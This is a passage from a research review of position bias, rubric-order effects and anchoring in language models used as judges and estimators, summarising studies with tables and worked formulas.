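Small and cheap models tended to have more position bias, but a model's maker did not reliably predict its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 60 times the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can also have little overall lean towards either position and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped, as Minimax M2.7 did with nearly a fifth of its verdicts. Its reversals may have gone in both directions, or many of them may have been noise, since it was also the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench.

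The flip rates are safer to rely on than the position bias scores. If a judge always names a winner, a position bias of 0.192 means that at least 38% of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped, but Norman and colleagues report a flip rate of only 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. The mismatch may come from ties, which MT-Bench allows and the two measures may have treated differently. If the bias score counted a tie as a failure of the first answer to win, a judge that often declared ties would appear biased even if it favoured neither position.

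JudgeBench gives a better test of whether difficulty matters, because the right answer doesn't depend on the judge. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the correct labels in about 96% of cases, flipped less often on JudgeBench. A strong judge may easily separate a pair that a weak one finds close, so the flip rate depends on whether the judge can tell the answers apart.

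Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. However, the researchers had switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and given Gemini a very short reasoning budget, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning reduces position bias.

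Even recent models give unstable verdicts when the candidates are nearly identical. In April 2026, @LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive verdicts, and on average the models picked the first version 63% of the time. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, reversed its choice most often, at 66%. Random verdicts would produce reversals only 50% of the time, so noise alone can't explain that rate. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, the same model changed its verdict in 11% of cases.

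The direction is no more uniform in recent models than it was in 2024. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports on three judges that compared summaries from SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142, favouring the second place in 68 cases and the first in 38. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second place in 273 cases and the first in 27. Yet when Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to questions, the first answer won most runs on 21 of 29 questions.

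### Good options and poor options

The quality of the candidates may explain such reversals. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that models tend to favour the first place when both options are good and a later place when both are poor.

The study tested three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on two tasks. In one, the model chose a wall colour for a child's room. In the other, it acted as a hiring manager and chose between résumés for one of four jobs: mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. GPT-4o-mini had written the résumés at specified quality levels, from outstanding to minimally qualified.

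Each task had four quality tiers. To check them, Yin and colleagues had the models compare every item with those in the tier below, and the higher-tier item won significantly more often. Each model had suggested its own colours, so these differed between models. GPT-4o-mini's best pair was Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and its worst was Onyx and Obsidian, both nearly black.

Each pair appeared equally often in both orders, so a model without position bias would choose the first option 50% of the time, however much it preferred one of the two. The actual percentages at temperature 1 were:

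| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

Every row starts above 50 and ends below it, but they cross 50 at different tiers. The effect was even stronger at temperature 0, where the model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and colour tier.

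With three options, the models again favoured the first in the best tier and tended towards later ones as quality fell, but sometimes they favoured the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle option in its third tier of colours (Eggshell White, Antique White and Ivory). With résumés at temperature 1, it chose the middle candidate 82% to 92% of the time in every tier except the best, where it chose the first candidate 90% of the time. In contrast, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle option in its second tier of colours at temperature 0, and chose the first and last equally often.

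Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training data. This comparison would favour the first option when it is above the standard and penalise it when it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither option consistently beat the other, because order effects are easiest to study in close pairs. Their percentages therefore don't show how often order decides real comparisons. In their follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025, chose the first colour 91% of the time in the best tier and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time in the others. But on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.008 and a flip rate of 7.4% for the same model.

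The selection required order to matter but did not determine which place would win, so it does not explain the switch from first place to second. The small number of pairs is a bigger concern. Each model saw one pair of colours per tier, so the tiers may have differed in something other than quality, such as how similar the colour names were. The résumés provide four pairs per tier, one for each profession, but the weaker ones listed fewer achievements and may also have been shorter. Because both tasks show the pattern, either explanation is less likely to account for all of it.

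GPT-4o-mini's other results fit the pattern too. In Yagubyan's test, it leaned towards the answer shown first, and the answers were good: the judges scored them above 9 out of 10 on average. The tests on summaries used a different task and different instructions, though, and either could have changed which position the model favoured.

An audit that reports only average position bias could miss a switch of this kind, because a judge that favoured the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones could have an average near zero. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, limits how large these opposing biases can be. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 3.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, so it can't have had large opposing biases there.

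### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

If two colours are equally good, a model that always picks the first does little harm to the person relying on it. The harm is greater if the model picks the first colour only because it is listed first and would otherwise pick the second. At temperature 0, the model picks the first colour every time in both cases, so its choices don't show which case applies.

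Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two options, $a$ and $b$, that are worth 5 and 5.1 to a model. Whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2, so $a$ wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it is first, and $b$ wins 5.3 to 5 when it is first. The model always picks the first option, even though it prefers $b$.

Now suppose that a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option, with every amount equally likely. When $a$ comes first, it wins if the random amount is at least −0.1:

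$$P(a\text{ wins when first})=\frac{0.4-(-0.1)}{0.8}=0.625$$

When $b$ comes first, it wins if the amount is at least −0.3:

$$P(b\text{ wins when first})=\frac{0.4-(-0.3)}{0.8}=0.875$$

Averaged over both orders, $b$ wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 62.5% of the time. If the two options had been worth the same, whichever option came first would have won 75% of the time, and each would have averaged 50%. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal a preference that does not show at temperature 0.

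Comparing two options in both orders, at temperatures 0 and 1, sorts a model's preferences into three categories. A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1. It is fragile if order decides the result at temperature 0 but the model picks one option more than half the time at temperature 1. The model is indifferent if order decides the result at temperature 0 and it picks each option equally often at temperature 1.

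Yin and colleagues then ran 600 comparisons of each pair at temperature 1, half in each order. They found a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. Most of these preferences were small, such as 55% to 45%. The largest were 65% to 35% for Hot Pink over Burgundy and 66% to 34% between two third-tier résumés, both from Llama 3 8B. Where there was a significant preference, order had overridden it at temperature 0.

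It is less clear that the preferences were about quality. The models answered with the name of a colour, so a tendency to produce one name more readily than the other would look the same as a preference for the colour. For example, Claude 3 Haiku chose Black over Hot Pink for a child's room by 61% to 39%, which may reflect a judgement about decoration or just a tendency to produce the word "Black".

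The method also fails when the position bias is very strong. If the bonus in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the first option would always win, whatever the random amount, and the options would split evenly despite the preference for $b$. Something similar probably happened with the résumés. In the worst tier, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second candidate about 100% of the time, even at temperature 1. That alone would split the two résumés 50–50, so the even split is no evidence that the model was indifferent between them.

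Measuring a small preference by sampling takes many comparisons. Even with 600, chance typically moves the result by about 2 percentage points, so a preference of 52% to 48% would be hard to detect. If a provider discloses token probabilities, evaluators can compare them directly in the two orders, as PriDe does for multiple-choice questions, without sampling hundreds of answers.

Yin and colleagues also propose using the bias as information about the candidates. If a model strongly favours the first position, both candidates may be good, and if it favours the second, both may be weak. The switch from first to second came at different tiers in different models, so anyone trying this would first have to find where it happens in the model they are using.

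### Order and gender

The résumé experiment also compared the effect of order with that of gender. Yin and colleagues paired male and female names, attached each name to each résumé, and showed every pair in both orders. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time. It chose the candidate in the position it favoured for that tier, first or second, 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates had the same gender. Order also had a larger overall effect than gender in the other two models.

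Gender mattered most where order had a weaker effect. With second-tier résumés at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 41% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6% when that candidate was a man. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception to the general result in the best tier, where gender affected its choices more than order did. It chose the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate 55% of the time.

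The comparison favours order over gender because Yin and colleagues selected résumé pairs in which order could change the result, but didn't do the same for gender. Both effects would probably be smaller among ordinary applicants, whose qualifications differ more, but we can't tell from the experiment which would shrink more.

The candidates' names also affected the choice. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the experimenters had picked common names of white Americans to avoid signalling race or class. Swapping the order of the candidates would not remove this preference.

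### Order inside a scoring rubric

A judge that scores one text at a time may still have to choose from a list. Its rubric often describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge must pick the description that fits best. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a multiple-choice question and test whether the order of the scores affects the choice.

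Six open-weight models scored each text ten times. Five runs used rotations of the list of scores from 1 to 5, and the other five used rotations of the reversed list, so each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever score the text deserved. This design also separates a preference for a position from a preference for a particular score, such as a tendency to give 4s.

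With five score options on SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the option in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each within about a point of 20%, which is an even share. The bias persisted when Xu and colleagues used two, three or nine options, and for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five.

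These shifts are smaller than those in the closest pairwise comparisons, but they can still change a ranking. When Xu and colleagues ranked several candidates by their scores, changing the order of the rubric changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. When candidates have nearly equal scores, a small shift is enough to put a different one on top.

The order of the criteria matters too. A prompt may ask for separate scores for coherence, fluency and relevance without describing what each number means. Xu and colleagues rotated six criteria for stories and four for summaries, keeping the scale fixed, and found that the order significantly shifted the scores. A summary's fluency score can therefore depend on whether the judge rates its coherence first.

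## Does a number in the prompt pull estimates towards it?

When a model estimates a quantity instead of choosing from a list, an irrelevant number in the prompt can pull its answer up or down, as a number from a wheel of fortune did with people in a 1974 experiment. Researchers test models for this anchoring effect with two designs from psychology.

In the first design, researchers ask a model whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, then ask for an estimate. For example, in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. In the second design, researchers mention an unrelated number before the question. They might say that a slot machine stopped on 114, then ask for the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

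A higher-or-lower question can look like a hint, because people seldom ask whether a country has more than 2,500 fjords unless 2,500 is a plausible figure. The slot machine's number gives no such hint, so a model has less reason to move its estimate towards it.

### Measuring the pull

Written as a formula, the anchoring index is

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}}-\text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

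Suppose a model's median answer is 180 after an anchor of 100 and 340 after an anchor of 500. The index is (340 − 180)/(500 − 100) = 0.4, so the answers moved 40% as far as the anchors did. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the answers match the anchors. Huang and colleagues put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

For unrelated numbers, Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the number, using the relative error:

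$$\text{relative error}=\text{mean}\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}}\right|$$

If a model estimates the pelican's weight at 10 kg without the slot machine and 13 kg with it, the relative error is 0.3. Unlike the index, this measure ignores direction, so a move away from the anchor counts as much as a move towards it. Random variation in the answers also raises the relative error. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, with or without an anchor, has a relative error of about 0.21 when its answers are paired at random.

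A sentence about a slot machine might also change the answer regardless of the number it contains. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, controlled for this by replacing the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Their models chose from nine possible values, shown in 20 random orders to even out order effects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors lowered the average estimate by 14% of the range of options and high anchors raised it by 20%. Together these shifts give an anchoring index of roughly 0.34, compared with about 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

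### How often models are anchored

Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors, with 60 higher-or-lower questions and 40 that mention an unrelated number. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values. The annotators kept questions that common models were unlikely to know the answers to, so the results don't show how often anchors affect estimates of familiar facts.

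The researchers usually collected 100 answers per question under each condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, they required a significant difference and a relative error above 0.2. The percentages of anchored questions were:

| Model | Higher or lower | Unrelated number | All questions |
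|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 34.2 | 51.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6 | 36.8 | 46.3 |
| Falcon3 7B | 38.5 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

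The highest figure, for Qwen2.5 0.5B, is the least reliable. Huang and colleagues dropped questions with too few usable answers, and the percentages imply that only 38 remained for this model, two of them higher-or-lower questions.

The two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest overall anchoring rates, but only slightly below GPT-4o's. On the 60 higher-or-lower questions, GPT-4o was anchored on 22, Qwen3 on 20 and DeepSeek-R1 on 19. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on unrelated numbers.

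The average index for higher-or-lower questions ran from 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.618 for Llama 3.2 1B. Six of the 11 models were within or above the human range. These averages are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign whenever a model's answers moved the opposite way from the anchors.

In this table, larger models tend to be anchored less. By contrast, an earlier study, Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that the stronger models consistently followed high and low hints. According to Huang and colleagues, the hints in that study included expert opinions, and moving towards an expert's figure can be reasonable. A stronger model may simply be better at recognising a hint.

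### Early layers and partial remedies

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B to find where the anchor acts inside the model. This method runs the model once on the normal prompt and once with part of the input corrupted. It then repeats the corrupted run while restoring one internal state from the normal run. If this brings back the original answer, the restored state carried information that mattered to that answer.

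The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through the early layers, before the middle of the network. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no influence on its later estimate. So in this model the pull seems to come from reading the number rather than from having answered that the true value is above or below it. The evidence covers only ten questions on which the model had been anchored, and the layers involved may differ in other models. Owusu and colleagues found the effect in early layers in Llama models but in middle to late layers in Qwen models.

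Huang and colleagues concluded that the influence is shallow and that other information might dilute it. They tried several remedies on two models, with these effects on the percentage of anchored questions:

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
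| Fine-tune on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Contrast the final layer with a low layer | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Contrast the final layer with a high layer | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Have the model set its own standard first | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The best result was a drop of ten points, and most of the remedies made Llama worse. Having the model set a standard before answering lowered Llama's rate from 38% to 19% on higher-or-lower questions but raised it from 29% to 33% on unrelated numbers. With the same remedy, Qwen2.5's rate fell from 43% to 35% on higher-or-lower questions and rose from 35% to 50% on unrelated numbers. Some of these increases may be noise, since a remedy that makes answers more variable also increases the relative error.

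### Known facts and invented quantities

SynAnchors deliberately left out facts that models know well. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compared general-knowledge questions with questions about invented commodities, which no model could know anything about. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on both kinds of question, each with high and low anchors.

On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0. On invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose cites a figure of about 0.49 for people, from earlier psychological research.

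Bose also tested prompts that said the task was a study of anchoring bias. This didn't change the result on known facts, and it raised the index on invented quantities only from 0.95 to 1.01. The difference should have been large if the model had been acting out a famous experiment. Telling the model to be agreeable or sceptical also had little effect. About 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities rejected a very small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

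As with the ceiling effect in multiple-choice tests, the 0 on known facts doesn't show what the model would do when unsure. The result near 1 is just as hard to interpret, because an invented commodity has no true price. The anchor therefore can't make the estimate less accurate, and it may be the only information the model has. Bose gives equal weight to the possibility that following the anchor is rational.

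Averaging the anchoring index over known facts and invented quantities would be misleading. With half the questions of each kind, the average would be about 0.5, close to the human figure, although the model did not behave like a person on any single question. People often know a little about a quantity, and their estimates move part of the way towards the anchor. Bose did not test the model on questions that it partly knew.

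### When following the number is sensible

A standard rule of statistics shows how much weight an outside number deserves. Suppose a model's own guess is $m$, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the prompt contains an independent estimate $a$, with an error variance of $\tau^2$. If neither is systematically too high or too low, the best way to average them is

$$\hat{x}=w\,a+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

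Raising $a$ from 100 to 500 raises the answer by $400w$, so the anchoring index equals $w$. The earlier example fits a model whose own guess is about 233 and which gives the anchor a weight of 0.4:

$$0.4\times100+0.6\times233\approx180,\qquad 0.4\times500+0.6\times233\approx340$$

An anchoring index of 0.4 gives the right weight to an outside estimate if the variance of the model's own error is two-thirds that of the outside estimate's error. A number from a wheel of fortune should get no weight, so the same index would be a bias in that case.

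The rule also accounts for both of Bose's extremes. When the model has learned the answer, $\sigma^2$ is close to 0 and so is the weight. When it has no information about the answer, $\sigma^2$ is very large and the weight approaches 1, provided that the number could be an estimate. Because the index can rise with ignorance even without a bias, a test for bias also has to check whether the index falls when the source becomes worthless.

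Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, kept the number the same but attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and to a reliable reference source in the other. The test had 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that doubling an estimate counts as much as halving it.

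With numbers described as random, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. This is much clearer evidence of bias than Bose's result, because the questions had true answers and the prompt said the number was irrelevant. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, which had repeated the anchors for Bose's invented quantities.

The index was also small for two of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The GPT-6.1 Sol result is weak evidence, because a pilot showed that the model could already answer too many of the questions, and Jhang dropped the planned significance tests on its anchoring. Jhang points out that a model that can already answer a question may reasonably ignore even a number from a reliable source. SynAnchors questions that were obscure to 2025 models may no longer test anchoring in the strongest models of late 2026.

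### Confidence and small shifts

The weighting rule depends on how sure a model is, which can differ from how often it is right. Owusu and Feldman tested this distinction in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026). They reported that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to anchoring. Resistance can also be a drawback, since a confidently wrong model will ignore a number that could have corrected it.

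Uncertainty has a similar role in order effects. As with order, an anchor can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its final answer.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured these hidden shifts in six small, older models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The prompts followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment and used the same anchors, 10 and 65. They replaced African countries with other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries, because the models might have seen the original in training.

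Instead of collecting answers, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the average:

$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

The high anchor usually raised this average, and the typical shift was 7.17 percentage points. With anchors 55 points apart, this gives an index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original human experiment. Other pairs of anchors, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, mostly shifted the average in the same direction, although Llama 2 7B's average sometimes moved the opposite way.

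A shift in the average doesn't show that the models adjusted their estimates a little each time. A model that repeated the anchor 13% of the time and otherwise ignored it would produce almost the same shift, 0.13 × 55 = 7.15 points, while its median answer might not move. The calculation also assumes a percentage answer, though the models might have written something else. None of the six models is recent, so the study mainly shows how to detect small effects, and its method works only on models whose token probabilities are available.

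### Haggling over a price

In a negotiation, the opening offer is an anchor that one party chooses deliberately. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated sales of 161 items from a set of online classified ads. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with a target price and a randomly chosen personality. They ran 322 negotiations per condition. They gave neither side instructions about anchoring in the baseline, told the seller to open above its target price in the second condition, and also warned the buyer about this tactic in the third.

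Takenami and colleagues reported the results as utilities, which convert directly into prices. On the scale below, 0 is the buyer's target price and 100 is the seller's:

| Model playing both sides | Baseline | High opening offer | High offer, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 97 | 83 |

The high opening raised the final price in all four models, and the warning reversed only part of the increase. In one apartment negotiation, the seller's target price was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.

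In 32 of the 50 pairs of negotiations that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4o buyers reported greater satisfaction after paying more. The researchers suggest that a buyer may regard a discount from a high opening price as a success. Similar gaps between outcome and satisfaction occur in people. The buyer's assigned personality had no detectable relation to how much the anchor affected the price.

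These higher prices are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. A buyer can infer something from an opening offer about what the seller will accept, so the offer deserves some weight. If both sides concede a fixed amount at a time, a higher opening price also leads to a higher final price without changing either side's view of what the item is worth. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder throughout. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, which a pull towards the opening price wouldn't explain by itself. The simulations show that the tactic works against these models, but not how much of its success comes from anchoring.

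### Does longer reasoning help?

Takenami and colleagues also tested reasoning models as buyers. Without a warning, the seller's tactic raised the price by about 28 points on the same scale when the buyer was OpenAI's o1, no better than the 26 points for GPT-4o. With a warning, the increase was 14 points for o1 and 22 for GPT-4o. The price rose less with QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, than with Qwen2.5 itself, by 18 points rather than 29 without a warning and by 0 rather than 14 with one. For o1, reasoning seems to have helped mainly by letting the model make better use of the warning.

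In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on bias by varying how long the same model could reason. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model can't isolate this effect, because their training differs too. Kraishan gave seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, managerial decisions with and without an irrelevant detail, to test for anchoring and five other biases. Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases.

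The models did not always reason for as long as Kraishan allowed, so the test covered a narrower range of reasoning lengths than the limits suggest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 used more than 1,500 at every limit, but its reasoning could not be switched off, so its results don't include a comparison with no reasoning.

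A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five of Kraishan's anchoring questions. With so few questions, the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

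## Does seeing an earlier score change a model's grading?

An LLM judge often grades the same piece of work more than once. For example, a model may revise a draft until the judge's score reaches a threshold. If the old score stays in the prompt, it may act as an anchor when the judge grades the new draft. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

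### An old score in the prompt

The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. There were five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them all to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that seemed excellent or poor. Each judge saw each text in three conditions:

- with no information about earlier attempts
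- with a note that the text was a revision
- with the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score

The prior score was a random number below 4, so it always indicated that the previous attempt had failed. It was unrelated to the quality of the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. Compared with no information, the prior score and the details around it had these effects:

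| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
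| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Scores fell clearly in five models and barely in two. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable drop, and its rise in acceptance could be due to chance. A small drop in score can matter if many texts are near the acceptance threshold. Gemma's scores fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 points.

The results are less certain than the number of calls makes them look, because repeating a call 100 times measures a judge's response to one text precisely, but there were only 20 texts. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied so much between texts. Averaged over the judges, the drop was 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for each of the other three tasks. The newest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

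### A wrong label in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A small Llama model had classified 441 items as compliant, drifting or prohibited. According to human labels, it was right on 219 and wrong on 222. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 classify the items again.

Without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the first model's 222 errors (21.6%). It corrected 51 when the prompt only marked the item as a revision, and 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included the wrong label. For the 219 items that the first model had got right, the researchers picked a wrong label at random. Including this label in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items that GPT-4.1 classified correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label shown in the prompt on 17.

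These results show that GPT-4.1 follows earlier labels, but not that hiding the labels would improve its accuracy overall. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 items, or 48.8%. The first model was about as accurate, at 49.7%, so some deference to its labels is reasonable. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so the results don't measure how many mistakes correct labels would have prevented.

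### Is this anchoring?

The drop in scores has at least two possible explanations. The judge's grade may move towards the prior score, or the judge may mark down any text that has already failed once. Both explanations predict lower grades here, because every prior score was below 4 and most of the texts were fairly good. Varying the prior score could separate them. If the grade moves towards the prior score, a prior score of 1.0 should lower it more than one of 3.9.

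Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, which they chose because the effect was strong there. The average score was 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to about 0, while the probability of a 4 rose from 0.07 to about 1. These probabilities were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a penalty for having failed before than anchoring on the earlier score.

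But the first digit does not show changes after the decimal point, such as a drop from 4.5 to 4.2. An average of 4.36 means GPT-4.1 was giving fractional scores.

On a summary that the researchers used to test remedies, the size of the number did matter. Each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's grade by 0.27, which corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.27. The weighting rule for outside estimates gives a rough check. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.25 on average without a prior score, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475. A judge that gave the prior score a weight of 0.27 would therefore average

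$$0.27\times2.475+0.73\times4.25\approx3.77$$

The actual average was 3.82. The result for the summary therefore fits ordinary anchoring, and the result for the creative text fits a penalty. One text of each kind is too few to tell which result is more typical.

The prompts with a prior score also had an attempt number and a different layout, so the score may not account for the whole effect. A better test would put an irrelevant number in the same layout, or give a mediocre text a prior score of 4.9 and see whether its grade rises. In the compliance data, showing a random wrong label raised GPT-4.1's agreement with that label from 11.4% to 18.7%, which is some evidence of a pull towards a specific value.

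A ceiling effect could also have produced the drop, because a score near 5 has little room to rise. To check this, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without a prior score. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the ceiling can't explain the whole drop.

### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the summary. They prompted GPT-4.1 either to analyse each criterion separately before scoring or to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

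| Prompt | No prior score | With prior score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the shift. The warning raised scores by about the same amount with and without a prior score, so the rise from 3.82 to 4.04 when a prior score was shown isn't evidence that the warning worked. It did reduce the effect of each extra point in the prior score from 0.27 to −0.01, which suggests that it removed the pull towards the number but left a penalty for having failed before. Step-by-step analysis increased the effect of each extra point to 0.51.

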